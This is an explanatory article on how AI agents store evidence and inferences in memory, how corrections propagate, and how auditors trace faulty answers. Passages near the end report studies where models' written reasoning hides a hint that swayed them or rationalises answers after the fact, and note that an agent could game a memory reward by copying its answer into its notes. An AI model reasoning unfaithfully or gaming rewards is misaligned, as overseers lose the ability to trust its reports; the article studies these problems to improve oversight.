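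In 1986, Johan de Kleer published a version that handles disagreement better. As *PACMI* (2026) explains, Doyle's system relabels beliefs when a justification fails, while de Kleer's records the sets of assumptions under which each belief holds, so that several alternatives can exist side by side. For the Harrow Bridge, the labels would be:

- Lorne was 63: {E1, E3, E4, E5}
- Lorne was 65: {E1, E4, E5, E6}

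If the sources disagree and neither corrects the other, the system can keep both answers and show that they differ only in E3 and E6. It can also switch between them without repeating any reasoning. However, the alternatives multiply with each disagreement, so ten independent disagreements with two sides each allow up to 1,024 combinations.

The full lists of citations that LongHarness asks for are much like de Kleer's labels, but LongHarness does not use them to withdraw anything.

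### Lemmalog and the problem of natural language

*I accidentally turned LLM memory into program analysis* (Zomer, 2026) describes a modern system of this kind called Lemmalog. Zomer uses language models to look for security flaws in software, and found that after a few hours a model would keep reasoning from observations that had turned out to be false.

In Lemmalog, the model only translates what it reads into structured facts. An engine for Datalog, a logic programming language, then applies rules to them. In one example, an attacker controls object A, A points to object B, and B belongs to the operating system's kernel. A rule combines these facts into the conclusion that the attacker controls a kernel object. If a debugger later shows that A does not point to B, the engine removes the conclusion without calling the model.

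The engine must also keep a conclusion that still has support after a correction: if *c* follows independently from *a* and from *b*, removing *a* alone must leave *c* in place. For example, a flaw may still be exploitable by a second route after the first has failed. Lemmalog therefore records every way it derived a fact, and a user can request that record to see what supports a conclusion.

However, pieces of evidence may be less independent than they look. The *AlphaBet* prompt tells the agent to note cases such as three articles that all rely on one press release. If the press release is wrong, none of the three articles supports the conclusion any longer, but a memory that links only to the articles would keep the conclusion.

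Lemmalog would handle the Harrow Bridge case well if somebody had written a rule for calculating a person's age when a mill closed. Once the date changed, the engine could update the age to 65 by itself. But a document agent gets questions nobody planned for, and most of its inferences don't follow a rule written in advance. Zomer also acknowledges that the engine can't stop a model from inventing facts during extraction. The engine will derive all the consequences of a false fact as reliably as those of a true one.

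Several recent systems apply truth maintenance to ordinary sentences and let a model supply the dependency links. In Doyle's design, the program that drew an inference also recorded what it had used, so the links were correct by construction. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), by contrast, a model infers the justifications from a dialogue while seeing only part of the stored memory. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that if the model misjudges a dependency, the system may miss a revision or make one it shouldn't.

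One precaution is to treat a possible dependency as a guess until the system has checked it. In *TRACE* (2026), a scanner proposes many pairs of statements where the later one might invalidate the earlier, and a verifier then compares each pair with the original observations. For example, a traveller's confirmed change of destination is a reason to discard recommendations for the old one, but a later conversation about trains doesn't justify discarding an itinerary just because both concern travel.

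Rebuilding a conclusion is also less dependable with a language model. *MemShift* (2026) points out that databases and software build systems benefit from invalidation because they rebuild their results deterministically. A model that reconsiders the same evidence may word its conclusion differently or reach another one, so it makes sense to rebuild only the conclusions that a change affects.

### Can models trace the effects of a change?

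*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests whether models can do this tracing themselves. The benchmark has 24 invented case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. A program first builds a graph of events, evidence and conclusions that records which depend on which, then uses it to write questions and calculate their answers. A language model then turns the graph into prose.

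Some questions test how a correction affects other conclusions. If a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated, for instance, the system must determine which conclusions no longer hold and which independent evidence still supports. Others ask for the order of a chain of evidence, which of two conflicting accounts to believe, or what would have happened if a discovery had come earlier. Moharir and colleagues removed 190 of the 1,604 questions because models could often guess the answers without the file.

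No system that worked from the case files answered more than 22.4% of the remaining questions fully correctly. When the researchers replaced the prose with the graph itself, the best model reached 54.6%. On cascades, they report 18.2% without the graph and 81.8% with it.

The 18.2% figure probably covers only models that read the whole file, since it is hard to reconcile with the memory service Supermemory's partial-credit score of 0.71 on cascades. The best model reading the whole file scored 0.36, and the best model with the graph scored 0.94. All four memory services in the test, including Hindsight, beat every model that read the whole file on cascades but did poorly on most other tasks.

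Supplying the graph also changed the format of the evidence from prose to structured data. To separate the effects, Moharir and colleagues gave two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the whole case or just the entries needed for each question. These are their average scores over all six kinds of question:

| Format | Whole case | Needed entries only |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17.8% | 38.4% |
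| Structured data | 54.2% | 58.9% |

Finding the right entries in prose and reading them in that form are each a large part of the difficulty. But even when given the right entries in structured form, the models got about 41% of the questions wrong. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

People find such questions hard too. Moharir and colleagues gave engineering students the relevant entries for 60 questions, mixed with some misleading ones, and took the majority answer of three students for each. The majority answers were correct for 38 of the 60 questions, but for only 5 of the 10 about cascades. In a separate check of the benchmark, one common mistake was to keep a conclusion after the evidence behind it no longer held.

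The cascade results support recording dependency links as the agent reads, since models did much better when they had the graph. They also suggest that the harness, rather than a model, should follow the links. The program that generated the questions found every affected conclusion by tracing the graph, and a harness could do the same. An agent's own graph would be less accurate than the one in the test, because a model would have to build it from prose.

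### When the old statement stays in view

Marking an entry as superseded may not be enough if the model can still see it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this with numbered statements and instructions in the prompt that higher-numbered statements are newer and replace older ones. If an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the right answer is Kyd.

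For each of 74 questions, the researchers prepared two sets of four statements. One contained the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. The other was identical except that the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements.

With only unrelated statements, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly. Adding the old version cut its accuracy to 44.6%, and it gave the old value in all 41 failures. The larger and newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%, and it also gave the old value in all nine of its failures.

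The old values often match what the models learned in training, since Beaumarchais really did write the play. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore don't claim that a statement's age alone explains the effect. Training can't fully explain it either, because both models answered correctly when the old statement was absent. Seeing the familiar answer in the prompt seems to have made them return to it. The effect might be weaker for an invented mill, which has no familiar date. The experiment also used only two models from one family, and it reused questions from the development of the prompt.

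Still, the result is a good reason to keep superseded entries out of the list that the model reads and store them where the harness can retrieve them. LongHarness does this only in part. Its evidence bank shows the model active entries, but the context window still holds the full history of the run, including the passage with the old date and the turn in which the model recorded it. SLEUTH is worse in this respect because it repeats every old fact at every turn.

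### Separating the evidence from the rule

Another remedy is to change how the model uses conflicting statements. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, worked with the same kind of numbered statements. They compared asking a model for the answer directly with a procedure in two steps:

1. The model lists every retrieved statement that matches the question, with its number, and does not choose between them.
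2. A separate step picks the statement with the highest number.

The second step ran once with a model and once with ordinary code. Both methods received the same ten retrieved statements. The model throughout was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The average covers collections of four sizes, from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens.

| Method | Average | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.2% | 61% |
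| List matches, then a model picks | 76.0% | 82% |
| List matches, then code picks | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from listing the matches first. Replacing the model with code in the second step added only two points on average, and nothing in the largest collection. GPT-4o-mini could apply the rule once it had a clean list, but it did poorly when it had to find the relevant statements, ignore its prior knowledge and apply the rule all at the same time.

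The comparison does not isolate the effect of the separation, because the direct method also used a different prompt and output format, and a higher randomness setting. Even so, the procedure resembles a structured memory on a small scale, because the model writes down what the sources contain before it draws conclusions from them.

For multi-hop questions, Reddy and Challaram resolved conflicting statements at each hop before moving to the next. On the largest collection, this method answered 27% of questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o. The best published result from other systems was 7%, but those systems were general-purpose and not built around the rule for choosing the newest statement. Most remaining failures began with a wrong answer at the first hop, which made the later answers wrong too.

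The procedure had no advantage on 45 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, answering 26 correctly to the direct method's 29. Of the five that only the direct method got right, three were yes-or-no questions, one asked for the value before the current one, and one required combining several values over time. Picking the newest value is wrong for the last two, so an agent should keep superseded entries somewhere in case a user wants an earlier figure.

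### Reusing a stored answer after its premises change

An agent that saves its answers for later tasks may also reuse one that was correct for the original question but is wrong for a similar one. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, found that such memories do the most harm when the old and new questions partly overlap. With little overlap the model mostly ignores the memory, and with nearly complete overlap the old answer is usually right.

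Their remedy, MemTrim, splits each stored case into small pieces of evidence, such as "founded in: 2016", and links the stored answer to the pieces it rests on. When a new question arrives, MemTrim finds the stored pieces that conflict with it. It withholds the old answer if

*D* ∩ *H* ≠ ∅

where *D* is the set of conflicting pieces and *H* is the set that the answer depends on. If the evidence still holds but the question is different, MemTrim passes the old answer on as a fact and labels it with the question it originally answered.

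This is close to truth maintenance, except that MemTrim decides separately for each question and doesn't change the stored case, which suits hypothetical questions. If a user asks how old Lorne would have been had the mill closed in 1960, the agent should ignore the stored answer of 65 without retracting it. But MemTrim links answers only to evidence, so it can't follow a chain of stored conclusions.

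Tang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions, using the memory system Mem0. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the "changed" columns, the new question shares much of its evidence with a stored case, but the old answer no longer applies.

| Memory | CounterLogic, still applies | CounterLogic, changed | RippleEdits, changed | CLADDER-Derived, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 84.7% | 68.9% | 58.4% |
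| Mem0 | 93.4% | 79.4% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Mem0, stored answers removed | 85.7% | 85.5% | 72.6% | 58.4% |
| Mem0 with MemTrim | 94.8% | 88.5% | 75.3% | 64.9% |

Ordinary memory helped when the old answer still applied but otherwise did harm. On CLADDER-Derived, a set of questions about cause and effect, it lowered accuracy by 13 points. Removing the stored answers and keeping only the facts prevented the harm, but on CounterLogic it also lost almost all of the benefit. Eywa and MemIR, which store no separate conclusions, make a similar tradeoff. This tradeoff matters less for an agent that answers one question about a set of documents and then stops, because it has few old answers to reuse.

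A much simpler method came close to MemTrim. Tang and colleagues instructed the model to prioritize information in the current question over the memory, and it scored 93.8% on CounterLogic when the old answer applied and 85.4% when it didn't. MemTrim's lead was larger on the changed CLADDER-Derived questions, at about six points. The instruction works when the new premise is in the question itself. In a long document, the correction may be hundreds of pages away from the statement it replaces, so the agent needs a link between them.

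## Using the memory to find where an answer went wrong

When an agent gives a wrong answer, someone has to find out whether it missed a fact, misread one or reasoned badly, because each fault needs a different repair. Several designers argue that separating evidence from inference makes this easier. Their argument comes down to three claims:

- A reader can check each evidence entry against the passage it came from.
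- A reader can check each inference entry against the entries it cites, without rereading the text.
- A reader who has done both can tell which step failed.

If the claims hold, using the memory to find an error avoids a lot of rereading. LongHarness answers questions about roughly 100 million tokens of Treasury documents, which is too much for anyone to reread to check one figure.

Reading an agent's memory is interpretability in a limited sense, because the reader examines only what the agent wrote. Other interpretability research studies the computation inside the model, which a memory doesn't show. An agent could also write down sound reasoning that had no effect on its answer, so researchers need a separate test of whether the answer depends on the entries.

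### Selection-Inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, built an early system of this kind for short logic problems. It alternates between two calls to a language model:

1. **Selection.** The model receives the question and a list of statements, and picks the few it needs for one step of reasoning.
2. **Inference.** The model receives only those statements, without the question, and writes one new statement that follows from them.

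The program then adds the new statement *f*ₜ to the list *C*ₜ:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ∪ {*f*ₜ}

After a fixed number of steps, the last inference is the answer.

In one example, the question is what colour Greg is, and the list includes the statement that Greg is a lion. The model selected the statements that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are often white. It then combined this rule with the statement about Greg and answered "white". The steps show that the model based the rule on a single lion.

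Because the inference call never receives the question, the model can't settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write out its selection freely, it often made up facts, so they had it score the statements already on the list, and the program took the highest-scoring one. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also limits selection to statements in the list.

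On ten sets of problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 59% with this method, 41% when it wrote all its reasoning in one go, and 3% when it answered directly. The 3% score partly reflects answers in the wrong form, since the same model scored 57% when it only had to choose among given answers. After further training on one collection of problems, the inference call got more than 99% of single steps right. Selection was harder, with exact matches above 80% for most problem lengths.

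Creswell and colleagues suggest that a person could spot a wrong inference, replace it and rerun the later steps, but their main experiments don't test this. The reasoning in their problems was also easier to audit than a document agent's, because every necessary fact was listed in a short sentence from the start and the last inference automatically became the answer. A document agent can fail to find a fact, misread it, or reach the right conclusion and then answer something else.

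### An audit for five faults

The table lists the checks in an audit, with the most laborious last. The examples use the invented Harrow Bridge and the question of how old its designer was when the mill that rolled its steel closed. The right answer is 63.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the inference entry it should come from. | Correct inference lost in the final answer | The entry gives the designer's age as 63, but the agent answers "1952". |
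| Read each inference with only the entries it cites. | Invalid inference | The agent subtracts 1889 from 1952 and gets 73. |
| Look for relevant evidence that no inference cites. | Evidence found but unused | The closing date is in the memory, but the agent answers that it is unknown. |
| Compare each evidence entry with its passage. | Evidence misread | The source gives the designer's birth year as 1889, and the entry gives 1898. |
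| List the facts the question requires and look for gaps. | Evidence never found | The memory has no birth date. |

The first three checks need only the memory. To look for misread evidence, the reader has to open a few passages, which is quick if the entries have precise source links. COSMIR's entries have none, so the reader would have to search the text for each fact.

Missing evidence is the hardest fault to confirm, because a memory can't list what the agent never found. An open question in the memory helps if the agent noticed the gap. The harness's log can then show whether the agent opened the right passage without recording the fact or never opened it. If it never opened the passage, the reader may have to search the source to see whether it contains the fact.

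### A faulty Harrow Bridge memory

Suppose the agent reads all four chunks, answers 42, and leaves this memory:

| Identifier | Statement | Links |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Ada Lorne designed the Harrow Bridge. | Chunk 1 |
| E2 | The bridge opened in 1931. | Chunk 1 |
| E3 | The Tarn mill closed in December 1952. | Chunk 2 |
| E4 | Workers at Tarn rolled the bridge's steel. | Chunk 3 |
| E5 | Lorne was born in January 1889. | Chunk 4 |
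| I1 | The bridge's designer was 42 when the mill closed. | E1, E2, E5 |

The answer matches I1, so the error occurred before the agent wrote its answer. I1 doesn't follow from the entries it cites, which support the conclusion that Lorne was about 42 when the bridge opened and don't mention a mill. The agent needed E3 and E4, which are in the memory, but no inference cites them. All five evidence entries match their passages and no necessary fact is missing, so the error is in I1, where the agent subtracted from the wrong year.

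Repairing this requires no further reading. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes that in such cases, once an agent has found the key evidence, a separate call should answer the question from the collected evidence, without the agent going back to correct its earlier reasoning. If the birth date had been wrong, the separate call would have repeated the mistake.

The audit turned up both an invalid inference and unused evidence, so the reader has to decide which to report. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, offer a definition that settles it. They look for the earliest decisive fault:

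*o*\* = arg min *t*ₒ, over all *o* in *D*

Here *t*ₒ is when the agent carried out operation *o*. The set *D* contains each faulty operation that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer, provided that everything before it was correct and everything after it had gone well. In the example, this is the step that produced I1. The closing date went unused because of the same mistake.

Suppose the agent had kept a free-text note containing only "Lorne was 42". At least two faults could have produced that number. The agent may have used the year the bridge opened, or it may have used the right closing date but misread Lorne's birth year as 1910. To find out, the reader would have to find both dates in the text again.

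A fuller note without any fields would also have exposed the mistake, though, such as "Lorne, born in 1889, was 42 when the bridge opened in 1931". The reader needs to know which facts the agent combined, and a format with dependency links makes the agent state them every time. An inference field without links, like COSMIR's, helps less because it would show that 42 was a conclusion but not which facts it came from.

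### Where LongHarness fails

Huang and colleagues sorted the failures of their system, LongHarness, into three stages. Retrieval succeeds if the agent finds the required evidence. Editing succeeds if the agent keeps that evidence, reconciles it, and uses it in its final decision. Transformation succeeds if the answer is then exactly right. On the second version of OfficeQA Pro, which has 90 questions on 1,435 documents, the success rates were 87.8% for retrieval, 87.3% for editing and 79.7% for transformation.

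Each rate covers only the questions that passed the stage before, so their product is the share of correct answers:

0.878 × 0.873 × 0.797 ≈ 0.611

The rates can also be turned back into numbers of questions. The table compares LongHarness with Codex and with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, all running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Harness | Correct | Evidence not found | Evidence found but not kept or used | Evidence used, answer wrong |
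|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHarness | 55 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Codex | 38 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Code | 32 | 25 | 10 | 23 |

LongHarness's largest group of failures, 14 questions, happened while it was using the right evidence, so better searching would not have fixed them. For Codex and Claude Code, the most common fault was missing evidence.

The stages are coarser than the five faults. An invalid inference and a correct inference lost at the end both count as failures of transformation, and misread evidence has no category of its own. The counts are also small and come from a single run of each harness.

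The auditor was a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and Huang and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. It examined only the wrong answers. Every correct answer counted as having passed retrieval and editing, even if the agent had guessed.

In an audit in *MemForest* (2026), a paper on conversational memory, a model judged whether the text given to the answering model contained the evidence it needed. For three memory systems, the judge reported missing evidence for 29 to 37% of the *correct* answers, compared with 5 to 12% for the other systems. Either the judge overlooked evidence, or the answering models often got questions right without it. In both cases, the judge's report that evidence was missing for a wrong answer doesn't establish that this caused the error.

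### Where SLEUTH fails

Liu divides SLEUTH's failures on MuSiQue's 405 four-hop questions into three groups. SLEUTH made reasoning errors on 32.1% of all questions, ran out of turns on 11.1%, and gave the right words along with extra ones on 4.4%. Together with the 53.1% it got right, these add up to 100.7%, so Liu seems to have counted about three questions twice.

Liu defines a reasoning error as a wrong answer from an agent that had retrieved relevant evidence, and concludes that inference is the main bottleneck. That may be right, but the analysis can't separate bad inferences from several other faults. A fourth category, "other", is empty for every set of questions, which suggests that leftover errors were counted as reasoning errors.

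In support, Liu reports that the agent had retrieved at least three quarters of the supporting paragraphs in 96% of its wrong answers. But for a four-hop question, that can mean three paragraphs out of four, and the missing one may have held the fact the agent needed. The agent may also have recorded the contents of a retrieved paragraph incorrectly. Some of these failures could therefore come from missing or misread evidence.

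The memory seems to have played little part in this diagnosis, since Liu gives the same breakdown for ReAct, which keeps no separate notes, and classifies 35.8% of its four-hop questions as reasoning errors. Checking SLEUTH's numbered facts and hypotheses could have shown how many of its reasoning errors really were invalid inferences, but Liu doesn't report such a check.

Liu describes one case in detail. The question was which city borders the one where a person went to work during the gold rush, in the state that has the Shakespeare Bridge. SLEUTH recorded as a confirmed fact that Samuel Brannan worked in San Francisco during the California Gold Rush. It then looked for neighbouring cities and answered Daly City. The reference answer is Rio Linda, which borders Sacramento, a city Brannan founded.

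According to Liu, the recorded fact is true, so comparing it with its source would not reveal the mistake, which was to assume that the question meant San Francisco. Liu mentions no hypothesis that states this assumption, and a reader can check only the steps the agent wrote down. The question is also vague enough that a careful reader might have made the same assumption.

Accurate entries can often lead to wrong answers in other kinds of memory too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without a memory but failed with one. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory and looked for the first turn where they diverged. In 52% of the failures, the agent had followed an item in its memory. The item was wrong in 20% of the failures. In the other 32%, the agent applied a valid item where it didn't belong, misused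 it, or overlooked a better one. Checking the items against their sources could have caught the wrong ones, but most of these failures had a different cause.

### The Reflector as an automatic auditor

In MARDoc, the Reflector does part of this audit before the system answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the Reflector can trace an error to either incorrect evidence or flawed reasoning because each reasoning step cites its evidence.

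In the survey question about trade with China, the Reflector detected that the percentage and the total referred to different groups. It could do so because the memory listed both figures and the multiplication separately. If the memory had contained only the result, 700, the Reflector would have had nothing to compare. The error resembles the Harrow Bridge fault, where the agent also used a real figure for the wrong purpose.

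The Reflector is prompted mostly to check completeness and has no separate way to report that a step is invalid. It also can't detect misread evidence, because it is never given the document. Chen and colleagues don't measure how often it identifies the right fault.

The paper does report how the Reflector performed without the structured memory, which the Refiner writes. On MMLongBench-Doc, the full system scored 57.1%, while the version with the Reflector but no Refiner scored 45.9%. The version with neither scored 50.2%, although it took the most frequent answer from three runs. Having the Reflector audit the raw history was apparently worse than having no auditor. This supports giving an auditor a short, organised record. It doesn't show that separate fields made the full system better, because removing the Refiner also made the Reflector's input longer and noisier.

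### Tracing faults through a log

Deng and colleagues measured how well language models can locate faults in conversational memory systems. Five of them annotated 160 real failures, identifying the faulty operation in each from a log of what the system had stored, changed and retrieved. Models then attempted the same task in three ways. They read the log as a flat list, searched it without the links between operations, or followed those links from the original messages onwards. The figures show how often each model named the same operation as the annotators.

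| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the flat log | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| Search the log without links | 9.4% | 46.3% |
| Follow the links | 14.2% | 38.1% |

Even the best combination missed more than half the faults, although the models received the correct answer, which a user wouldn't have. Links were also less useful than you would expect from the argument for interpretability. The stronger model did better overall when it searched without them.

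Whether following links or searching worked better depended on where the fault lay. With GPT-5.4, following links worked slightly better on Mem0, where many faults arise while the system extracts or updates facts. Searching worked far better on EverMemOS, where most faults arise later, when the system retrieves facts and answers. Deng and colleagues observe that the searching model tended to look up words from the correct answer and jump to the last few operations. Links seem most useful for tracing an early mistake that has effects much later.

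These logs were tens of megabytes in size, so the results may not apply to a document agent's memory of a few dozen entries. Also, none of the systems separated evidence from inference.

Imperfect tracing was still useful. When Deng and colleagues used it to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, the system's score on the LoCoMo conversations rose from 59% to 67%. When they rewrote prompts without locating the faults first, the score fell to 45%.

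### Can people find the faults?

*MemTrace* shows that people can trace errors through a memory's history. Its annotators all worked from the same kind of record, so the study can't show which format is easiest to use.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of dependency links. The researchers studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In a preliminary survey, nine experienced users looked for mistakes in a plain-text example, and four reported that they couldn't trace premises to conclusions. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which splits the reasoning into sentences, draws lines from each conclusion to its premises, and flags likely errors.

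One participant used the memory on a question about which New York Yankee had the most walks in 1977 and how many times he batted. The model had first given a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure". The participant followed the links and found that later steps repeated the statistic as established, with no new evidence. They also found that the model had gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but dropped that line of reasoning before making the comparison it needed.

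Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating mistakes and 5.81 for the clarity of the links. One complained that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Another found that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

These ratings are participants' opinions of a tool, and the study had no group that did the same tasks with plain text. The participants also had the automatic flags to guide them, so the ratings don't isolate the value of the links. In a separate test, the flags caught 80% of the errors, but about seven in ten flags were false alarms. ReasonDiag also relies on links that a model reconstructs from a finished chain of thought, whereas a structured memory records them during the task.

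No published study seems to have tested whether separating evidence from inference in a memory helps people find faults more accurately or quickly. Liu calls SLEUTH's reasoning "inherently more interpretable" because the agent writes out its memory at every turn, and Chen and colleagues make their claim about tracing errors in MARDoc, but neither paper measures the benefit.

In a simple experiment, researchers could take correct runs, plant one of the five faults in each, and give people the same contents as separate fields with links, as separate fields without links, or as free text. They could then measure how often people named the planted fault and how long they took. The version without links matters because the links, more than the separate fields, helped locate the fault in the Harrow Bridge case.

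## Testing whether the answer rests on what the memory says

An audit can trace a wrong answer through the memory only if the agent used the memory to answer, and it may not have. Suppose an agent correctly answers that the designer of the invented Harrow Bridge was 63, and its memory contains the right dates and the right subtraction. The agent could still have reached 63 without them:

- If the bridge were real and well known, the model might remember the answer from its training.
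- If the passages were still in the context window, the model could read the dates there and ignore its notes.
- The model could settle on 63 early, perhaps by guessing, and then record entries that fit.

The main objection to treating a memory as an explanation is that the agent's answer may not depend on it. A memory is faithful if the answer depends on its entries, whether or not those entries are accurate. If the agent misreads the designer's birth year as 1898, records it, and therefore answers 54, the memory is faithful and an auditor can find the mistake. If every entry is correct but the agent got its answer elsewhere, the auditor will find no errors and won't learn how the agent reached its answer.

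Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether an answer rests on what the memory says. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, points out that a correct answer may come from the right memory, a misleading one, the model's training or a superficial overlap in wording.

### What research on written reasoning suggests

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in chains of thought. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

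Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a related fault without planting hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and argued plausibly each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but under 1% for DeepSeek R1, so the problem depends heavily on the model and the test.

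A structured memory can also fail to show what influenced an answer. If a user adds "I think she was 65" to the question and the remark sways the agent, no evidence entry will record that influence. But unlike an ordinary chain of thought, a structured memory lets a harness withhold the sources and the history from the model that writes the answer, so that the model has only the question, the memory and its training.

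### Which designs leave a way around the memory

In COSMIR and MARDoc, the last call receives only the question and the memory. SLEUTH and LongHarness keep the history in view, so a reader can't assume that the answer came from the memory entries. For example, a LongHarness agent could take a date from an old result, work out its answer, and then cite whichever entries seem to fit.

Withholding the history protects only the last step. In MARDoc, the Explorer finishes each round with a candidate answer, and the Refiner receives that answer before it writes the memory, so it could choose evidence and reasoning steps that support it. The Reflector's answer would then depend on the memory, but the memory would be a justification written after the fact. COSMIR has no candidate answer until the end, but the model receives the question whenever it draws inferences, so it could guess the answer early.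 Selection-Inference had stronger protection because its inference call never received the question.

None of these designs prevents the model from using what it learned in training. This matters especially for HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, because their answers are in Wikipedia.

### Answering from the memory alone

For an agent that keeps its history, the simplest test is to take the history away:

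1. Give a fresh call the question and the final memory, and nothing else.
2. Compare its answer with the agent's.
3. Repeat with an empty memory, to see how much the model can answer from training.

If the fresh call can't work out that the bridge's designer was 63, the memory probably lacks something the agent found elsewhere. If it can, the memory is sufficient, but the agent may not have used it. The test is too easy if an inference entry states the answer. When evidence and inference are in separate fields, a researcher can hide the inference entries and check whether the evidence alone leads to 63.

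Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, ran the basic version on 500 answerable questions from MMLongBench-Doc. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, looked at page images and had to write a finding of up to 40 words, with its source page, after every retrieval. A separate model, Qwen3-14B, then tried to answer from the final memory. They measured

*P* = *n*₁₀ / (*n*₁₀ + *n*₁₁)

where *n*₁₁ counts correct answers that the second model could also reach from the memory, and *n*₁₀ counts correct answers that it could not.

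The agent answered 172 questions correctly, but for 43 of them (25%), its memory was not enough to support the answer. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agent the right pages instead of making it search, this rose to 77 of 181 correct answers (42.5%), perhaps because an agent that can see the right page has less need for notes. In a typical bad note, the agent wrote that a chart "shows trends" when the question required a specific percentage.

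Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden much of this. With the right pages supplied, the agent got 36.2% of the questions right and the second model got 30.2% right from memory, a gap of only six points. The gap would be larger without the 47 questions that the agent answered wrongly although the second model could find the right answer in its memory.

With an empty memory, the second model answered only 2.6% correctly, so training knowledge explains very little on this benchmark. Zhou and colleagues tried only one second model, so some of the apparent gaps in memory may be that model's own failures. The 75% of correct answers that passed the test are not necessarily faithful, because a memory can contain enough to answer the question even if the agent didn't use it.

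Zhou and colleagues also used the test in training. They started with an agent trained to imitate a stronger model, then trained two versions of it with reinforcement learning. One version earned reward only for correct answers. The other earned 2 points for a correct answer with a sufficient memory, 0 for a correct answer with an insufficient memory, −0.1 for a wrong answer with a sufficient memory, and −1 for a wrong answer with an insufficient memory. The results cover all 1,082 questions.

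| Training | Accuracy | Correct answers the memory couldn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.8% | 17.7% |
| Then reward for answers | 43.2% | 19.9% |
| Then reward for answers and memory | 45.4% | 17.2% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent more accurate but its memory slightly less adequate. Rewarding both correct answers and adequate memory improved accuracy further, but the share of unsupported answers ended about where it began. An agent could also game this reward by deciding on an answer and copying it into its memory. Zhou and colleagues considered penalizing such copying but decided against it because a legitimate finding often contains the answer too. If the memory had separate fields for evidence and inference, the agent could instead be rewarded only when its evidence entries are sufficient.

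### Deleting an entry

A deletion test shows whether the agent needs a particular entry. For the question about the Harrow Bridge, a researcher would delete the birth date of its designer, Ada Lorne, and the inference that she was 63, since the agent could otherwise take the answer from that inference. The agent should then report that her birth date is missing or search for it again. As a control, the researcher would delete the year the bridge opened, which the question doesn't require. Each version needs several runs because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason.

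If the agent stops answering 63 only when the birth date is removed from memory, it needed that entry. If it still answers 63, it may have used the history or its training, or the memory may have held the same fact in another entry.

Srivastava's method tests memories from the other direction, by adding them one at a time to an empty context. The model answers a question without any memory, then with one memory, then with an altered version of that memory. Two differences in score summarise the result:

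utility = *s*(with) − *s*(without)

stability = *s*(with) − *s*(altered)

The test used GPT-4.1 on 87 questions adapted from the LoCoMo conversations, with scores from 0 to 1. The 491 memories included invented ones designed to mislead.

| Type of memory | Number | Average utility | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 89 | +0.307 | +0.027 |
| Irrelevant | 348 | −0.009 | 0.000 |
| Harmful | 54 | −0.033 | +0.001 |

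The utility scores show that the useful memories, as a group, affected the answers. The stability scores are harder to interpret. Altering a useful memory hurt the answers less than a tenth as much as removing it, so either the alterations left the important facts intact or the model didn't depend closely on the wording. Testing faithfulness would require changing the fact itself and predicting the new answer.

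Adding memories one at a time also works badly for multi-hop questions. No single entry about the Harrow Bridge is enough to calculate an age, so Lorne's birth date would score zero even though the answer depends on it. Deleting the birth date from the full memory would reveal the dependence. Srivastava's 87 questions mostly avoid this problem because they have only 89 useful memories in total, about one each.

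The method is useful for research, but an agent couldn't use it to check itself, because calculating the scores requires the reference answer. Srivastava also used the dataset's labels to filter out harmful memories, so the system's perfect record of avoiding them doesn't show that the scores alone would have been enough to identify them.

### Changing an entry

Changing an entry is more informative than deleting it because it allows a specific prediction. If a researcher changes Lorne's birth date from January 1889 to January 1879, an agent that relies on that entry should answer 73, a number it is unlikely to give by accident.

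With separate fields, the same method can show which field the agent relies on. The researcher changes the birth year in the evidence field, the age in the inference field, or both:

| Birth year in evidence | Age in inference | Answer based on the evidence | Answer copied from the inference | Answer that bypasses the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 63 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
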